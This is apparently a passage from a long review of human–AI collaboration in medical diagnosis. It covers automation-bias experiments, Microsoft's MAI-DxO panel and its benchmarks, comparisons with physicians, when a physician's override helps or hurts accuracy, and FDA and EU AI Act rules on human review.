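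Unanimous advice is usually more likely to be right than divided advice, so some of the extra reliance on it is sensible. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In their experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from photographs alone, from its specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

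Participants who saw the separate assessments followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect came from the cars on which the assessments agreed. Visible disagreement, which was meant to prompt a second look, did not change people's decisions. Participants could not have known that agreement meant nothing here, and they reasonably took it as a good sign. A physician advised by a panel of near-identical agents is in much the same position, because the agents' agreement is little evidence that they are right.

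Plain-language explanations raised accuracy slightly, again mainly by leading people to follow correct advice more often. Participants given both explanations and separate assessments scored 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those given neither. Participants would have scored 75% if they had followed the AI every time.

Agreement between the two advisers made people follow the AI more than they did with no second opinion in the car experiment, but not in the film-review experiment. Anyone can form a view of a film review, but few people can price a used car from its specifications, so people may rely on agreement mostly when they know little about the subject themselves. If so, agreement would influence a specialist reading about a common disease less than a junior doctor facing a rare one. Agreement can also lead people to the right answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question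 answering with two AI agents, people who revised their answers relied on agreement between the agents in 55% of 682 cases, and all of those final answers were right.

None of these experiments asked physicians to diagnose anyone, and the evidence from clinicians is limited to what they said. Most MDTRoom participants said they started with the disputed data, and the psychiatry clinicians studied by Koh and colleagues found more grounds to challenge a report from several agents. Both findings hint that disagreement prompts checking. Even this kind of evidence is missing for the other expectation, that a unanimous panel makes physicians accept more errors.

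### Showing dissent, confidence and evidence

The closest thing to a test on physicians is a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received three recommendations with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating, averaged from three language models of different families.

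The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The score covered both sound and flawed recommendations, so the gain already accounts for any good advice that the traffic light led physicians to reject. The result is encouraging, and it measures performance rather than opinion. It does not show which part of the display helped, because physicians saw the traffic light and the benchmark figure together.

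Planted errors probably also make the method look more effective than it is. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes itself, so other models were not especially likely to share them. The studies of correlated errors showed that models are more likely to share genuine mistakes, and three models that shared one would approve a wrong diagnosis.

Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement between models. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 20% average 70%, as do three ratings of 70%. In the first case, the low rating may reflect a specific problem, such as the missing electromyogram, that a physician would want to know about. In the second, all three ratings indicate mild uncertainty, and there may be nothing specific to check. A display could keep the traffic light and add the lowest rating with its reason, but the trial did not test this.

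Vote counts have the opposite problem, because they show dissent but not how much it matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that their panels were right far more often when the agents had agreed from the start than when they had split and then converged, yet the final count would be "3–0" in both cases. Mishra and colleagues propose telling people what disagreement implies about the system's reliability. For a panel, that would mean showing the first votes together with the panel's past accuracy after such votes, measured on the hospital's own patients.

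They also propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, because displaying agreement mostly made people more compliant. The drawback is that the absence of a warning then signals agreement to the physician. The proposal fits with Zhu and colleagues' view that conflicts should be shown to the clinician as unresolved uncertainty.

The way an explanation for a minority view is presented matters because it can persuade people as well as inform them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different forms of explanation on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Many panels produce ranked lists, and a wrong answer may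 seem more carefully considered when it appears above several alternatives.

Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict instead of printing each side's case. For the man with chest pain, two polished arguments for a heart attack and one for a torn aorta would leave the physician to work out where they differ. It would be more useful to say, "Two agents did not use the blood pressure in the left arm." Someone would have to check this, but a link to the nurse's note would make that quick.

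Links to the record are promising because they let physicians verify a claim without judging the whole argument. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on advice depended more on whether they could check a claim independently than on whether they had an explanation. Requiring a link would have exposed the fictitious electromyogram at once, because there was no result to link to, but it would not have exposed a finding that the agents left out. None of these trials measured how such links affect physicians' accuracy.

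Physicians could also see second opinions only on request. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in a third experiment, in which 336 people could press a button to see one. Overall, people with the button again relied less on both wrong and right AI advice. Those who pressed it followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. They may also have been more careful to begin with, since they chose to press it. Physicians who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis would have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

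## How accurate the final diagnosis is with and without the physician

Adding a physician to a panel of AI agents improves diagnosis only if the two together are right more often than either would be alone. A full test would use the same cases to compare the panel alone, the physician alone, and the physician working with the panel. The best-known study of a medical panel compared only the panel alone with physicians alone. Most studies of physicians working with AI have used a single model rather than a panel.

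### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the system with a built-in critic mentioned earlier, has five roles, and one language model plays all of them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe what each role does:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after every new finding.
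- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

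After discussing the case, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, only if its certainty passes a threshold, commits to a diagnosis. Each role covers a part of the diagnostic work rather than a medical specialty. Only Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of diagnoses, so there are no separate first opinions to compare and no early votes to base escalation on.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one of the study's cases. For months, a patient had suffered falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet that rarely included fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

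Dr. Challenger may be more useful than the critics in some other panels because it can ask for a new test, while a critic that only reads the discussion can't add evidence. In cases where MAI-DxO and the plain model disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while the plain model seemed to stick to its first impression. They did not report results for a version without Dr. Challenger, so how much it contributed to the benefit is unknown.

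### A test that begins with a few sentences

Most of the panels described so far received a finished case description. Nori and colleagues instead turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, and the participant, human or AI, has to ask for everything else.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If a participant orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case. An earlier version replied "Not Available", so participants could tell they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

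Another model then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians also scored 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans, and disagreed with the model on five. In four of those, they thought the model had been too strict.

The test also adds up what each diagnosis would cost. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions from the participant. Each diagnostic test costs what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. The totals exclude computing, which costs about 15 cents per case.

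In one case, a question replaced several tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, also using o3, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. A real patient might not have admitted it so readily.

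### The panel against physicians working alone

In October 2026, *Science* published a newer version of the study, in which MAI-DxO ran on GPT-5. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set, made up of more typical emergency cases (from 325 patients, according to DoNews), MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

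These leads are large, but the physicians worked under unusual conditions. The 2025 version tested 21 physicians, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window, spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and could not look anything up, because the published cases are online. Their average accuracy was 20%, and the best physician reached 41%. Primary care doctors would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and no specialists took part. The *Science* study also compared the panel with generalists working individually.

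Access to references raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%. Consulting a cardiologist or another colleague might have raised it further, but the study did not measure that. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had objected to bold claims based on an early version that had not been peer reviewed, and in their title they call the comparison "the wrong question". The study has since been published in *Science*, which resolves the first objection. The second still stands, because a hospital has to decide how its physicians should use a panel, and no physician in the study worked with one.

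The difficult cases also included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that is not there. In everyday practice, where most headaches have no serious cause, a panel that is good at finding rare diseases could do harm by looking for them too often. The emergency cases partly address this gap, and the panel's lead over physicians was smaller there.

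### How much the roles add to the model

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right, and the five roles raised that to 83.2%. The share of the lead over physicians with references that GPT-5 would have had without the roles is

(78.9 − 36) / (83.2 − 36) = 42.9 / 47.2 = 91%

The remaining 4.3 percentage points correspond to 13 of the 304 cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) and Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) also give results for other models.

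| Model | Cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Difficult | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | Difficult | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Difficult | About 72% | Almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | About 85% | About 85% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most from the five roles but still scored well below GPT-5 alone. On emergency cases, the roles made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 alone did better on those cases than the 80% reported for MAI-DxO, so a newer model can outperform a panel built on an older one.

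GPT-5.5's 15-point gain on the difficult cases is harder to interpret. With the simple prompt, it scored about seven points lower than the older GPT-5, which suggests the prompt suited it poorly. Part of the gain may therefore come from fuller instructions rather than from the five roles. A fairer comparison would give a single role equally detailed instructions about listing alternatives, looking for contrary evidence and choosing tests.

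The roles have a clearer effect on cost. With GPT-5, according to DoNews, they reduced the average bill for visits and tests from $8,409 to $5,430. Physicians with references spent less, at $4,725. A budget version of MAI-DxO, which is given the price of each test and can cancel the test, diagnosed 80.9% of cases correctly at an average of $2,241. Reports that MAI-DxO is cheaper than physicians are therefore true of this version but not of the one that scored 83.2%.

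Running several panels can raise accuracy further. In the 2025 version, a single panel using o3 scored 81.9%. When several panels worked through each case independently and another panel chose among their diagnoses, the score rose to 85.5%, and the average cost rose from $4,735 to $7,184. That cost includes every test that any panel ordered, and a real patient would have to undergo them all. It doesn't show which tests were painful or risky.

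### Tests on real hospital records

The AI's lead is smaller in studies that used ordinary hospital records. In April 2026, *Science* published a study of o1-preview, a single OpenAI model from 2024, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It included the records of 76 emergency patients, according to M3 Global Research. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to hospital admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, a difference of about nine of the 76 patients.

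*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an agent called MIRA with ten physicians on past hospital cases. MIRA and the physicians had to request examinations and tests under the same conditions. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, and the physicians 78.1%. Four of the physicians were board-certified, with 7 to 11 years of practice at a German university hospital. The other six ranged from a newly licensed doctor to a blood and cancer specialist with 15 years of experience.

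| Test | AI | Physicians | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| o1-preview, emergency records | 67% | 55% | 12 points |
| MIRA, hospital records | 87.8% | 78.1% | 10 points |

The studies scored answers differently, so only figures within the same row are comparable. Even so, the size of the models' lead seems to depend heavily on which patients and physicians a study includes. The models in the last two rows are also older than those in the first two, and current models would probably have a larger lead on the same records.

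"AI alone" is a slightly misleading description of tests on patient records. Before o1-preview was given an emergency chart, a nurse had taken the patient's temperature and someone had asked where the pain was. By admission, the chart also included results from tests a physician had chosen to order. The model and the physicians in the test both relied on that work, so their scores compare how well each interprets a record and don't measure how well each would have managed the patient from arrival.

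Microsoft's next study, also with Beth Israel Deaconess, will involve real patients. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it will test how well MAI-DxO can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Begeek reports that patients who agree will talk to the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the physicians'. This protects the patients, but it again measures the panel and the physicians separately.

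Google has tested AMIE, its conversational AI, alongside physicians at the same hospital. DoNews reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE from home while a physician supervised every conversation live. The doctor who later saw the patient could first read the conversation or a summary of it. It was a feasibility study, and AMIE's main task was to prepare for the visit.

### Physicians with a model at hand

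Randomised trials show that giving physicians a capable model does not guarantee better diagnoses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and conventional resources, and half could use only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from four points in favour of conventional resources to eight points in favour of GPT-4.

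The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases. It scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, although the plausible range was wide (two to 30 points). So the physicians with access to GPT-4 gained little from a tool that was apparently better at the task than they were.

How the physicians used GPT-4 may be part of the reason. They had no training in writing prompts and could decide what to ask it, if anything, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, every physician had to paste in the full case, and scores were higher with the AI than with conventional resources.

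The benefit also depends on the task. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to gain accuracy when people were the better partner and lose some when the AI was. Most of these experiments were not medical, and they predate current language models.

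The endocrinology study described earlier shows the same pattern among physicians. PULSE alone put the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases. All five physicians who answered before seeing its suggestions had lower final accuracy than that, as did some of those who used it from the start. The physicians diagnosed more accurately with the agent than without it, but adopting its first choice would usually have been more accurate still.

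### Pooling opinions instead of choosing between them

A physician's diagnosis can also be one of several that are combined into the final diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (*PNAS*, 2025). They combined 40,762 differential diagnoses that physicians had written for 2,133 short case descriptions with lists from five language models. A program matched different names for the same disease and merged the ranked lists into one, without any discussion among the physicians or models.

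Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. This held across medical specialties and levels of experience. Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

Merging the models' lists can recover a diagnosis that they have ranked too low. As a simplified example, suppose the right diagnosis is D, and a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point.

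| Contributor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | D | B |
| Model 2 | B | D | C |
| Physician | D | E | F |

With the models' lists alone, B wins with 1.33 points, while A and D have one each. Adding the physician's list raises D to two points, so D wins. If the physician had mistakenly put E first and left out D, E would have had only one point and B would still have won.

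The physician does not have to be as accurate as the models for this to work. Suppose that two models each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. Both are right about 70 patients and both are wrong about ten, and for the other 20 only one of them is right. If the two models agree, the system uses their answer, and if they differ, the physician chooses between them. A physician who picks the right model for 12 of the 20 raises the total from 80 correct diagnoses to 82:

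70 + 12 = 82

This physician might diagnose only 60 of the 100 patients correctly when working alone. That matters little, because the system uses the physician's opinion only where the models differ, and in those cases the physician does better than a coin toss. But if the physician tends to make the same mistake as the model that is wrong, and picks the right model for only eight of the 20 patients, the number of correct diagnoses falls to 78. As with shared errors in panels of agents, a new member's value depends on when that member is wrong as well as how often.

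Unlike physicians who receive a panel's report, the physicians in this study wrote their lists without seeing any AI opinion, which kept their errors independent, and they had no power to overrule the group. A physician who reads the panel's report first and then decides may lose both advantages. The study also used models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Physicians have less to add to a model that already finds nearly everything they would find, and these data don't show how much they would add to the models of late 2026.

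### Whether a physician's override lowers accuracy

If the AI is more accurate than the physician, letting the physician overrule it could make the final diagnosis worse. Whether it does depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the physician replaces with the right one, and h the share of its right answers that the physician replaces with a wrong one. The accuracy of the final diagnosis is then

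a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

The physician improves on the AI's accuracy only by correcting more of its answers than they spoil. If the AI is right in a fraction a of cases, and the physician corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction h of its right ones, then c / h must be greater than a / (1 − a). For example, a physician who corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones improves accuracy only if the AI is right in less than about 89% of cases.

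| AI alone | After the physician's review |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 92.3% |

A physician who corrects and introduces errors at fixed rates improves the final diagnosis when the AI's accuracy is below 89% and worsens it when the AI's accuracy is above that. This is because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the physician could change to wrong ones. If the AI is 95% accurate, a physician who corrects 40% of its errors lowers overall accuracy by changing more than about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

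This is a serious argument against letting every physician overrule the AI at will, and the endocrinology results fit it. But physicians can change when they overrule the AI. One who does so only for a reason that can be checked, such as a finding the AI did not have, might still correct 40% of its errors while changing only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the final diagnosis would then be right in 96.5% of cases.

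The best reason for a physician to overrule a panel is knowing a fact that the panel lacks. The clinician who learned that a patient's daughter had strep throat had information that Doctronic did not, and greater accuracy on written cases would not have made up for that. A physician can also gather facts by examining the patient in person, such as by pressing on an abdomen, watching the patient walk or noticing that someone answers differently once a relative has left the room. Tests such as Microsoft's cannot measure the value of an in-person examination, because the simulated patient reports every finding in words as soon as someone asks.

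However, a physician who finds a new fact could add it to the record and run the panel again instead of overriding the diagnosis. This may often be better, since the physician is good at finding the fact and the panel may be better at working out what it implies. The physician should enter only the finding, because the agents might copy a conclusion.

Patients' wishes give the physician a different kind of authority. Even if a panel were certain about the boy with the breast lump, his parents might prefer to wait three months before agreeing to a biopsy, and an elderly patient might not want a diagnosis that would lead only to treatment they would refuse. Someone has to discuss these wishes with the patient or family, but they affect which tests and treatments to choose and give the physician no reason to change the diagnosis.

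Rare failures call for caution even when average accuracy is high. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 250 cases can easily go unseen in a few hundred, as the example of Legion's first 250 requests showed. A hospital that sees 50,000 patients a year would meet that mistake about 200 times. A physician is a safeguard only if they notice it, and the trials of automation bias found that physicians often miss errors in an AI's advice. Fixed rules for the most dangerous conditions and regular checks of patients' outcomes may catch more of these errors than a tired physician would.

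The last argument for keeping the physician is that somebody has to answer for the decision. A patient can ask a physician to explain a diagnosis and can complain to a licensing board, which has no such power over a panel of agents because they hold no licence. This is a good reason to keep a named person in charge, but it doesn't show that the person makes the diagnosis more accurate. Holding the physician responsible is also unfair if the hospital allows five minutes to check a case that needs thirty.

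A disagreement can also lead to further checks instead of a decision for one side. For the man with chest pain, the sensible response to the dissent was a second blood pressure measurement and then a scan. Physicians will overrule fewer correct panel diagnoses if they first have to look for a test that would settle the matter, or ask a colleague who has not seen either opinion. These steps take time, which an emergency department does not always have.

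### What the law asks of the human reviewer

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the physician can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before use. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, such as heart tracings, or software that advises patients directly.

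In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers meet these conditions by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how it arrives at a recommendation and what its limits are. The final vote alone would be a poor basis for independent review, so a panel's report would be more useful if it linked each claim to the patient's record. The rule sets conditions for the software and does not specify how long a physician should spend on a case or when to disagree.

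Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, although the duties for such devices had not yet taken effect in December 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Another article requires hospitals and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

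A physician who judges only the cases on which the agents disagree would have trouble meeting this description for the other cases, because they could not reverse a unanimous wrong answer that they never saw. A hospital could give the physician access to every case, but this would help little unless the physician also had time to read them. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, so a hospital could satisfy both and still not know whether its physicians make the panel's diagnoses better or worse.
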